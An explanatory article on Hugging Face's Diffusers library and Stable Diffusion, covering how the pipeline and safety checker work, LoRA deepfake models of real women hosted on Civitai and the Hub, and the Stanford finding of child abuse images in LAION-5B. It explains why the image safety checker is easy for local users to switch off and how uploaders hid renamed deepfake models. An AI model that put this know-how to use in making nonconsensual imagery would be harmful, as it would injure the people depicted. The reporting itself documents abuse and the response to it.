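# Hugging Face's Diffusers library and its hosting of open text-to-image models

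## How Diffusers works and how it brought Stable Diffusion to the public

Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, a website where people publish and download machine-learning models, and maintains free software for using them. In July 2022 it released Diffusers, an open-source Python library for running and training diffusion models, which make an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. A month later the library became one of the first ways for the public to run Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with open weights, meaning that anyone may download the model's parameters and run them on their own computer.

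The Hub stores material in repositories, which are folders with a record of every change. A model repository holds a checkpoint (the file or files containing a model's trained weights) and usually a model card, a page describing the model and its limits. Other repositories hold datasets. A Space is a demo that runs a model in the browser. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* currently lists over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces. The site has grown fast. In 2025 it had 13 million users, and its public models passed 2 million and its public datasets half a million, according to Hugging Face (2026). Diffusion models are a small part of the models on the Hub. On the library's download page, Hugging Face advertises more than 30,000 checkpoints that Diffusers can load.

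On 28 August 2026, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported on the chipmaker Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face and the worry it had caused among developers, in *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*.

### The library and the model in 2022

Weights & Biases reported on the new library on 21 July 2022 in *Hugging Face Introduces HF Diffusers, Tools For Diffusion Models*. Few people then had access to the best-known image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen. Hugging Face said in its release notes, *Releases*, that it wanted to gather diffusion research from scattered repositories into one maintained project, reproduce systems such as DALL-E and Imagen in a form the public could use, and offer a simple interface for training models or running other people's checkpoints.

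Most of the systems in the first version were unconditional, meaning they produced images without a prompt. One of them, latent diffusion, could also generate images from text. Stable Diffusion uses the same method, so the library already had much of the necessary code when the model was released.

Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI, a London start-up, backed the project and handled the release. The training images came from part of LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion image links with captions. For the first few weeks, only researchers could get the weights, which Hugging Face hosted. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (18 August 2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had access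 and described unease that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures and toxic content. ActuIA reported that the model leaked and that users of the forum 4chan were generating nude images with it before the official release.

That release came on 22 August 2022. A week later, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that the model differed from DALL-E because its makers "released the whole thing". People could try it on a website. They could also download it, run it on a sufficiently powerful graphics card and use the results commercially. Version 0.2.3 of Diffusers supported the public checkpoint, and Stability AI's announcement linked to a ready-made notebook that used the library.

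### How the network learns to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, a program adds a known amount of noise to a picture and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate what the noise was. The noising formula is

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is random noise of the same size, and t is the step number, which runs up to 1,000 for Stable Diffusion. ᾱ_t (read "alpha-bar") starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as t rises, so the picture fades while the noise grows. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, which keeps the scale of the numbers steady. With the noise settings that Hugging Face published for Stable Diffusion, the noisy picture at the halfway step is roughly 0.53 times the clean picture plus 0.85 times the noise. At step 1,000 the clean picture's coefficient is about 0.07.

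The training objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many pictures, steps and draws of noise:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The term ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and θ stands for the network's weights. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption c in numerical form. The formula subtracts the estimate from the true noise, squares the differences and adds them up. Because the program generated the noise, it always has the true values to compare with the estimate, and the pictures need no labels except captions.

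A good estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because the first formula can be solved for x_0:

x_0 ≈ (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

This calculation divides by √ᾱ_t, which at step 1,000 magnifies any error in the noise estimate about fifteen times. Instead of going from pure noise to a finished image in one calculation, samplers therefore remove a little noise, run the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeat.

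### One prompt through the pipeline

In Diffusers, a pipeline is an object that connects a model's parts to turn a prompt into an image. Hugging Face's launch-day guide, *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022), followed the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" through the Stable Diffusion pipeline.

The first part is the text encoder. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into word fragments and pads the list to 77 entries. The encoder turns each entry into 768 numbers that represent its meaning in context. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, with its weights unchanged.

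Meanwhile the program draws a block of random numbers as the starting noise, using a seed so that the same seed and settings give the same image. The block is much smaller than the final image because Stable Diffusion works on latents, which are compressed versions of images. Its autoencoder (a pair of networks, one to compress and one to restore) shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 each. A 512×512 colour image has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values, while its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Hugging Face's guide gives the compression as 64-fold, counting only the reduction in height and width and not the increase from three channels to four.

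The network that estimates the noise is called a U-Net. It first reduces the latent to a coarser grid and then builds it back up, with shortcuts that carry detail from the first stage to the second. Cross-attention layers connect regions of the latent to the words of the prompt.

At every step the pipeline computes this estimate twice, once with the prompt and once with empty text, and combines the two by classifier-free guidance:

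ε̂ = ε_empty + w·(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

The difference in brackets is the change that the prompt makes to the estimate, and the guidance scale w multiplies it. At w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary estimate for the prompt. The default is 7.5, and Hugging Face recommended values between 7 and 8.5. If the network estimates 0.20 for one value in the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the guided estimate at the default scale is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely, but it reduces their variety and sometimes their quality.

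The scheduler uses the guided estimate to calculate a slightly cleaner latent. It also selects which of the 1,000 noise levels to use, since sampling doesn't need all of them. About 50 steps were usually enough. When Hugging Face generated its astronaut image again with 15 steps, the composition stayed intact, but the suit and the horse were malformed. After the last step, the decoder, the restoring half of the autoencoder, turns the latent into a full-size picture. The decoder runs only once, so the computationally heavy repeated steps all happen on the small grid.

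Stable Diffusion could run on a home graphics card. Its U-Net has 860 million parameters and its text encoder 123 million. Together they take up about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, or 2 at half precision, and the calculations need additional memory. Hugging Face first recommended a card with at least 10 gigabytes. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gave the requirement as 6.9 gigabytes. Three weeks after the launch, Hugging Face's *What's new in Diffusers?* (2022) reported that the library could run the model in 3.2 gigabytes by computing the attention layers in slices, with identical results and a 10% loss of speed. The same version added support for Apple's own chips, which cut the time for an image on an M1 Max from 214 seconds to 31.

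### Exchangeable parts and loading by name

The scheduler's arithmetic doesn't depend on the details of the U-Net, and Diffusers treats the two as separate objects with a standard interface between them. It does the same for the text encoder and the autoencoder. Hugging Face describes a repository in the Diffusers format as likewise having a subfolder for each part, with the weights in one file and the settings in another. An index file records which software class each part needs. A user writes one line of code with the repository's name, and the library downloads the parts, checks the index and assembles the pipeline.

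A researcher with a faster sampling method only had to write a scheduler. Katherine Crowson's K-LMS method, for example, was available in Diffusers before Stable Diffusion's public release, and users could substitute it for the default by changing one argument. Someone who had retrained the U-Net on new pictures could publish the result under a new name, and others could load it by changing the model name in their programs. The design also suited partial changes to a model, such as LoRAs, which are small add-on files that alter a large model's output without replacing the model. By mid-September 2022, users had shared more than 200 new "concepts" for Stable Diffusion in a couple of days, using a related technique that needs three to five sample images.

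Before the public release, Hugging Face tested whether the library produced the same pictures as the original research code, and found that two of its schedulers matched the original results exactly. Hugging Face's *Happy 1st anniversary 🤗 Diffusers!*, from 2023, includes testimony from users, selected by the company. A developer who goes by Simo complained that research code is often badly written and hard to follow, and said that with Diffusers it had taken only a couple of hours to start trying out ideas. Atila Orhon, who worked on a version of Stable Diffusion for Apple devices, said the team built on the library instead of starting from scratch because it kept pace with the field. The number of other projects that use Diffusers is less selective evidence. Hugging Face now counts over 14,000 on the code-sharing site GitHub.

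Stability AI published its own code alongside the weights, so anyone could build on Stable Diffusion without Diffusers. Loading a model by name also carries a security risk, because a repository can contain program code as well as weights. A Diffusers setting requires users to agree before such code runs. On 27 October 2026, Hugging Face issued a patch for a flaw that allowed a repository to bypass this setting, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the official notes.

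The library has since grown well beyond still images. Its current version, 0.43.0, dates from 12 November 2026, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* now puts video first in its list of what the models generate, ahead of images and audio. The October 2026 releases give an idea of the range:

- Qwen-Image 2.1 creates images and edits existing ones, and can take several reference pictures at once.
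- FLUX.3 Image Klein also combines generation with editing from reference images.
- Kandinsky 6 produces video with synchronized sound from a text or a picture.
- RFD4-Proteína designs proteins.

Some newer checkpoints also no longer need many sampling steps. One version of the editing model Bria Fibo 2.0 runs in four steps without classifier-free guidance.

Models have become larger too, and the library has two ways to reduce the graphics memory they need. Offloading keeps parts of a model in the computer's ordinary memory until the graphics card needs them. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of precision. The image-generating part of Qwen-Image 2.1 has 7 billion parameters, about eight times as many as Stable Diffusion's U-Net. They occupy 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but would occupy 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which again fits on a home graphics card.

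### The licence and the safety checker

The public release in August 2022 had two safeguards that Stability AI said it had worked out with Hugging Face's legal, ethics and technology teams. One was a licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), from CompVis, the earlier name of Rombach's research group. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. The licence permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. According to Hugging Face's summary, users may not deliberately produce or share illegal or harmful content, and they are accountable for the images they make. Anyone who passes on the weights or offers the model as a service must impose the same restrictions on the next user and supply a copy of the licence.

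The model was in a gated repository, meaning that users had to log in to the Hub and accept these terms on the model's page before they could get the weights through Diffusers. Hugging Face later added a note to its launch-day guide saying that users no longer had to explicitly accept the licence on the website, but the terms still applied.

The other safeguard was the safety checker, an image filter that blocks pictures it judges sexually explicit. It had not been part of the version of Diffusers that researchers used earlier that month. The checker works on the finished picture, after the decoder. An image encoder from CLIP converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. The checker then compares this embedding with a fixed list of others, each standing for an unwanted concept. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

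similarity(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity between two embeddings is close to 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity to any concept on the list exceeds that concept's threshold, the pipeline returns a blank image and a warning. Hugging Face advised users who got this warning to try a different prompt or seed.

A filter of this kind measures how closely a picture resembles listed concepts, so it will block some harmless pictures and miss anything the list does not cover. Lowering the threshold blocks more explicit images but also more harmless ones. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used two other classifiers to identify inappropriate images, citing the checker's high false positive rate. People therefore had ordinary reasons to want to do without the checker, besides wanting to make pornography.

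Neither safeguard can force a person who runs the model at home to comply. The licence is a legal promise, and a breach has consequences only if someone discovers it, identifies the user and takes action. On a private computer, the prompts and pictures need never reach anyone else. The checker is a separate part of a program that the user controls, and the U-Net can generate the same explicit images whether or not the checker inspects them. Stability AI described the checker as included by default and said that its parameters "can be readily adjusted". By 2023 Hugging Face was presenting the checker as optional for model creators.

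The safeguards had some effect on people who left them in place. A user who wasn't looking for nudity was less likely to come across it, and a business that built a service on the model had a written rule to pass on to its customers. But a company that keeps a model on its own servers has considerably more control, because it can filter every request, change the filter overnight and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. The operator of a Space has much the same control over that one demo. Once someone has downloaded the weights, neither Hugging Face nor the model's makers can take back the copy.

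## How small add-on files produced deepfake models of real people

Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion can alter it as well as run it. Retraining the whole model takes a lot of memory and produces another very large file. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021, avoids both problems by training only a small set of extra weights, which can be saved as an add-on file. Artists use LoRAs to teach a model a drawing style, but people have also used them to make tens of thousands of models that imitate real people, mostly women.

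### How a LoRA changes a model

A neural network keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For a matrix W, the method adds a correction:

W' = W + (α/r)·BA

Training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and leaves W fixed. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r keeps that strength roughly steady when the rank changes.

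Suppose W is a 768 × 768 matrix, like the attention matrices in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so each holds 6,144 numbers. Together they hold 12,288, about 2% as many as W. Their product BA is 768 × 768, so it can be added to W. When a list of 768 numbers passes through the layer, A reduces it to eight numbers and B expands those eight into 768 adjustments.

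A LoRA's narrow correction can't teach a model every new task, but it is often enough when the task is close to something the model already does. Stable Diffusion can already draw faces, skin and light, so a LoRA of a particular person only has to shift its output towards that person's features.

Training a LoRA takes relatively little memory because it changes so few numbers. For every number it adjusts, the training software usually stores the number itself, a gradient (the direction in which to change it) and two running averages of past gradients. At four bytes each, training all 860 million parameters of Stable Diffusion's U-Net takes nearly 14 gigabytes, not counting memory for the pictures. With a LoRA, the U-Net's fixed weights take up 3.4 gigabytes, and training the LoRA's own numbers adds very little.

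The files are also small enough to share easily. A LoRA that corrects 100 matrices of the size in the example has about 1.2 million numbers and takes up about 2.5 megabytes at two bytes per number, while the U-Net takes up 1.7 gigabytes. A Diffusers pipeline can load a LoRA on top of the model, and the user can strengthen or weaken its effect or combine it with other LoRAs. Many LoRAs have a trigger word, which the user includes in the prompt to produce the style or character the LoRA was trained on.

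Much of the demand is for add-ons unrelated to real people. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, listed the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai, a website for sharing image models and the pictures made with them. A LoRA that adjusts the amount of detail in a picture had 480,344 downloads by January 2025. Others on the list imitate manga line drawings, Chinese painting and 3D rendering. Several are for pornographic images, including one with more than 360,000 downloads whose name refers to undressing people.

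A LoRA can learn a face much as it learns a drawing style, from a small set of example pictures. Someone can copy a person's face without their cooperation, using only photographs, which are often available on social media. The finished file is small enough to post almost anywhere.

### How many models, and where

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the publicly downloadable models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face at the end of 2024. They relied on each model's metadata (its name, tags, description and download count) and, for ethical reasons, generated no pictures. They classed a model as a deepfake model if it was meant to depict an identifiable person, whether or not the pictures were sexual.

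The paper's first count covered only Civitai, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". The site's programming interface returned 34,439 models with this tag, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. The paper's headline figures of almost 35,000 deepfake models and almost 15 million downloads come from this count. Four in five of the models were also tagged "LoRA". Some of the people depicted had only a modest following, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The models were uploaded by 2,804 users, one of whom posted 975, while about half posted just one.

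Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar number with a different method. Civitai applied a "person of interest" flag to models of real people, and in January 2025 they found it on 33,804 of the site's 221,304 add-ons, or about 15%. They then had three language models identify the people from the file names, discarded uncertain cases and merged duplicates, which left 8,243 individuals. Acting was the most common profession among both men and women, and adult performance was second among women. The method can only identify people with a public record, so it leaves out private individuals.

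For a second count, Hawkins and colleagues compared Hugging Face and Civitai. They searched for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name; Flux is a family of open image models that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They dropped models with few downloads, kept only LoRAs from Civitai, and classified the remaining 15,349 models by hand, using their names and descriptions.

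| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Deepfake models based on Stable Diffusion | 11 | 799 |
| Deepfake models based on Flux | 186 | 1,085 |
| Deepfake share of models examined | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| Downloads of the deepfake models | about 78,000 in one month | about 1.48 million since upload |

The finding that 96% of deepfake models targeted women comes from this smaller, hand-checked set, in which gender was judged from the name. The paper gives the set's total as 2,083 models, but its table adds up to 2,081. The larger Civitai collection has no comparable check, but 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted women.

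Hugging Face hosted 197 of the deepfake models in the comparison, fewer than one in ten. Its share of downloads may have been larger, but the two sites' figures are hard to compare because Hugging Face gives downloads for the past month and Civitai gives the total since upload. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this difference could make Hugging Face look better than it should. A rough comparison is possible for Flux, which was only about five months old. Its deepfake LoRAs had 721,705 downloads on Civitai, or about 144,000 a month, compared with 75,632 in a month on Hugging Face. Civitai had almost six times as many Flux deepfake models but, by this estimate, only about twice the monthly downloads. The search also relied on names, so it would have missed any model on either site whose name mentioned neither model family.

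Making such a model took little effort. Some uploaders said they had used around 200 photographs, but many reported using as few as 20. An online tutorial advertised that training a Flux LoRA took 15 minutes on a high-end home graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from model descriptions and guides and did not train a model themselves.

### From downloads to images

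The 15 million downloads show that people wanted these files, but they can't be converted into a number of pictures or victims. One person may download a LoRA and never run it, while another makes thousands of pictures with it. Someone building an archive may download every model on a site.

Names and tags also don't reliably show how people use a model. On Civitai, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and only about 120 tags read "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Uploaders had reason to avoid such words because the site prohibited sexual pictures of real people. In the hand-checked set, 257 deepfake models also counted as sexual, mostly because they depicted adult performers. The share intended for sexual images could be much higher, but it can't be determined from metadata.

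Civitai let users offer a reward for a model or picture they wanted, and these offers give a more direct view of demand. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 offers posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for a real person's likeness. Only 24 of the 323 had adult-rated sample pictures, though the others may still have been meant for sexual use.

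The best evidence of actual use comes from the forum 4chan. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from a board where people request sexual images of others. Using automatic classifiers and some manual checks, they identified 24,105 AI-made sexual pictures and videos. A commercial detector attributed 42% of the fully synthetic pictures to the Stable Diffusion family. The forum's links led to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, 864 of which were LoRAs of specific people. Almost all of these LoRAs depicted famous women, 492 in total.

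Among the pictures and videos themselves, however, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. The exact share is uncertain because the classifier used to identify celebrities was right on 88% of a test set. Cui and colleagues attribute the pattern to newer methods that need only one photograph, which a model can alter or animate directly. If the pattern holds, removing LoRAs of named people would mainly help public figures. Private people face more danger from general editing tools, some of which are also on the Hub, according to a July 2026 audit covered by Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

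### Civitai's ban and the copies on the Hub

Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025 and announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May, Civitai said it would remove all models and images of real people, a change that its *Policy Update* (2025) described as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The ban applied to both celebrities and private individuals, and to innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. Civitai also cited new American and European rules, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a competing site, restricted celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

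Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the models disappeared. Users organizing on the chat service Discord had already begun to download models and reupload them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that did this in batches. Some activity may also have moved to 4chan, where *It Takes a Forum* (2026) recorded a brief rise in posts sharing such tools in July and August 2025.

The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model" on the Hub, so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivers kept the real names and sample pictures on a separate website, with links to the files on Hugging Face.

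Wagner and Cetinic had collected Civitai's model records before the ban, so the deleted models could still be traced. They gave 404 Media a spreadsheet listing each deleted model's name, former address and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. The reporter looked up the deleted models in the archivers' own index and followed the links to the Hub. 404 Media's July 2025 article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported more than 5,000 matches.

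Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the matches were at most about a tenth of them. The Hub may have held more, because the method could only find copies that the archivers had indexed. The word "nonconsensual" in the headline is based on who the models depicted and how people had used such models before, since 404 Media didn't examine what anyone made with the copies. The great majority depicted female celebrities, but two depicted a serving president, whom people might want to mock. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

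The Hub's role is easy to underestimate. In a later study, *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict, such as sexual content and copyright infringement. They found 23,947, of which only 621 were on Hugging Face. By following download links from an outside archive, they then found 3,820 more model files in 942 Hugging Face repositories. About 80% of these repositories had an empty model card or none at all, which left little text for a keyword search to match. The files cover every kind of prohibited model in the study, not just models of real people.

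### What Hugging Face removed

A week after 404 Media's report, the copied models were still online. Transformer, a publication about AI, then looked for models whose sexual purpose was explicit, which avoids much of the doubt about intent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of files with pornographic names that targeted female celebrities. Most were LoRAs for image generators specialized in pornography. One model was meant to produce sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. It had been on the Hub for almost five months, since well before Civitai's ban.

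Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without consent. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer that the company's team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", and asked people to report such content on the site or by email. She did not answer when asked whether Hugging Face looked for these models itself or why it had not acted on the earlier report.

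Hugging Face removed some of the models Transformer had reviewed after Transformer sent it their addresses. On 24 July 2025 several were still available, including a video model of the same actress. That model's description referred to a film she had made at 15. The most active uploaders still had their accounts, and a short search found many more sexual models they had uploaded.

Transformer returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. By then the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, and Hugging Face had removed some or all of the material posted by the uploaders in the first investigation, though most of their accounts appeared to remain. Transformer also found LoRAs for making nude images of members of Congress, a senior judge and other public figures. One user had uploaded more than a dozen of them.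 File names again linked the LoRAs to a pornographic image generator, and none had an age restriction. One depicted Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who spoke publicly in 2024 about the effect of seeing sexual deepfakes of herself. Transformer sent Hugging Face the links but had received no reply when the article appeared, and the article reports no removals in response.

Both times, journalists found prohibited models that Hugging Face had left online, and in 2025 the company removed the first ones only after the journalists had supplied the addresses. The investigations don't show how many other models the company found and deleted on its own, but they suggest that removing files one at a time was slow, given how few people were uploading them. The 3,820 files that Wang and colleagues traced came from just 424 accounts, so closing the accounts behind prohibited models could have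 stopped many uploads at once.

Even if a site deletes a model quickly, people may already have copied it elsewhere. Nearly all the sexual models in Cui and colleagues' forum study circulated through a single archive, and most had originally come from Hugging Face or Civitai. The original site had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them through other links.

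## Abusive images in LAION-5B and what was withdrawn

LoRAs build on what a model learned in training, and Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B. In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that this dataset included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Hub had distributed both the dataset and the models trained on it.

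### A dataset of links

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in 2022 with sponsorship from Stability AI, Hugging Face and Doodlebot. It started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected the addresses of images along with their alt text, the descriptions that websites supply for people who can't see the images. It then used CLIP to discard pairs in which the text didn't fit the image. About 5.85 billion pairs remained: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion in no identifiable language.

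Each entry holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores, including an estimate of how likely the image is to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, so the Hub hosted a very large table of text, and anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the images from their original websites. A scan of the files on the Hub would find no illegal images, but a laboratory that had followed all the links could have them on its own disks.

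LAION had tried to keep abusive images out of the dataset. Its filter used CLIP to compare pictures with a list of unwanted keywords, but Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that some of the keywords were poor choices. "Underaged", for example, is a legal category that an image model has little chance of recognizing. Thiel thought that LAION could have excluded all known abuse images if it had worked with a child protection organization. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a public chat from 2021 in which LAION's lead engineer wrote that the team had tried to remove illegal material but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

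### The search for known abuse images

In August 2022 someone reported a LAION-5B entry on the Hub that appeared to relate to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but they had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who later found this exchange, told 404 Media that the seven-month delay was "highly questionable". Champandard had also found an entry with a Spanish caption that seemed to describe child exploitation, and alerted Thiel.

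After Champandard raised the matter publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in the data and had found none. Thiel also found none when he first checked a sample supplied with the outside tip. He then began a systematic search in September 2023, which he described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

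American law doesn't allow most researchers to look at such pictures, so Thiel's team sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. At the service's default limit of five addresses a second, checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years. The team therefore began with the entries most likely to be illegal, judging by their keywords and by LAION's own "unsafe" scores. It examined more than 32 million entries in all, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about half a percent of the total.

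Comparing fingerprints in this way is called hash matching, and Thiel used two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 identifies an exact file. If someone crops a picture, or merely saves it again at a different quality, the new file has a completely different hash. PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, which describes what the picture looks like, so a small edit changes the hash only slightly. Two pictures a and b match if

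d(h(a), h(b)) ≤ τ

where h is the hash, d measures the distance between two hashes and τ is the largest distance that still counts as a match. A higher τ catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

LAION's metadata already included exact hashes, so Thiel could compare them with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of CSAM, without downloading any images.

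The team passed PhotoDNA's matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view them. Its staff rejected false matches and set apart cases in which they couldn't judge the person's age. Work on a related dataset, CommonPool, shows why this step was needed. CommonPool is also drawn from Common Crawl and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). When *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) checked images sampled from CommonPool, PhotoDNA returned 92 matches. The paper treated them as probable false positives because Google's Gemini had not flagged them, which is much weaker evidence than a trained analyst's judgement.

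The team then looked for more abusive images by searching for entries whose embeddings, which LAION had computed for each picture, were close to those of a confirmed image. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the multilingual data. The first scan produced 27 matches, and the search for similar images returned 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, which were copies of 43 different pictures, some appearing up to eight times.

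PhotoDNA recognizes only pictures already on its list. To look for others, the team ran unmatched candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organization, and sent the highest-scoring addresses to the Canadian Centre.

### Why the count is a minimum

Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, or about one in 5.8 million entries. The other suspected cases were unconfirmed but not necessarily harmless. Some press reports gave 1,679 instead of 1,008, and Stanford's catalogue lists seven revisions of the report by April 2024. LAION, which later worked with Thiel on cleaning the data, also uses 1,008.

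The true number is probably higher. About 30% of the links that the team checked were dead, and websites remove abuse images faster than most other content. The images behind those links may still have been online in 2022, when developers downloaded the data to train their models. The industry's lists of known images are incomplete, and LAION's "unsafe" scores, which guided much of the search, are sometimes wrong. Thiel told Hendrix that dead links alone might add 30 to 50%. His "gut feeling" was that the full number could be two to five times what he had found, but he had no measurement to support this.

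### The effect on the models

Before Thiel's report, child safety researchers had assumed that image models could produce CSAM by combining what they had learned separately from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. That explanation still holds. A model could make such images even if its training data included no abuse, and the confirmed images were a tiny fraction of LAION-5B. Thiel didn't claim that these images had greatly changed what the models produce, only that the material "likely does still exert influence".

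Repetition strengthens that influence because training minimizes the average error, so a picture that appears eight times in the dataset counts eight times as much as one that appears once. Earlier experiments, cited in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, had shown that Stable Diffusion can reproduce some training pictures almost exactly when given their captions. Thiel therefore worried that a model might generate people who resemble particular victims. Testing this directly would be difficult because it could mean producing illegal images.

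Including these pictures also wrongs the victims, whether or not it affects the output. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds and removes abuse images, told 404 Media that victims would not have expected a machine to learn from their abuse. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre warned that an offender could train a LoRA on old abuse pictures of one victim and generate new ones, even if the victim is now an adult.

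It is unclear how much of this material Stable Diffusion was trained on. The model used only part of LAION-5B, which Stability AI said it had filtered. When The Register asked whether that part contained CSAM, the company didn't say. Thiel's evidence suggests that it did. The first versions of the model were trained on a broad selection that included pictures with high "unsafe" scores, and most of the abuse images he found scored above 90%.

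Examining a finished model can't yet settle whether its training data included images of real people. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this an open technical problem. Existing tests work better on LoRAs trained on few pictures, but an investigator must already know which image or person to look for.

### What Thiel asked for

O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that Thiel wanted people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material". He advised anyone assembling a new dataset to check it against hash lists or work with a child safety organization. He also questioned whether developers should use photographs of children without their families' consent. According to IT World Canada, the report recommended limiting datasets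 scraped from the whole web to research, and training public models on better-vetted collections.

Thiel's main request to websites that host models was to stop distributing those based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures. The report called version 1.5 "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Later versions were less useful for generating such images because Stability AI had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2.0, which disappointed many users.

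The report also called on Hugging Face to provide better ways to report and remove links to abusive material. The company replied that it regularly worked with regulators and child safety groups to identify and remove such material. The industry already shares hashes of abuse images, and Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested to O'Brien and Hadero that it should do the same for misused models, which nobody was doing at the time.

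### LAION withdraws the data and returns it

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It removed them from its own site and the Hub, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) pointed out that it had only ever offered links. It also said, after speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of CSAM data.

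LAION later complained that it had heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION before publication. In computer security, researchers usually give the responsible organization time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it. LAION's complaint was reasonable, since earlier notice would have let it withdraw the links sooner.

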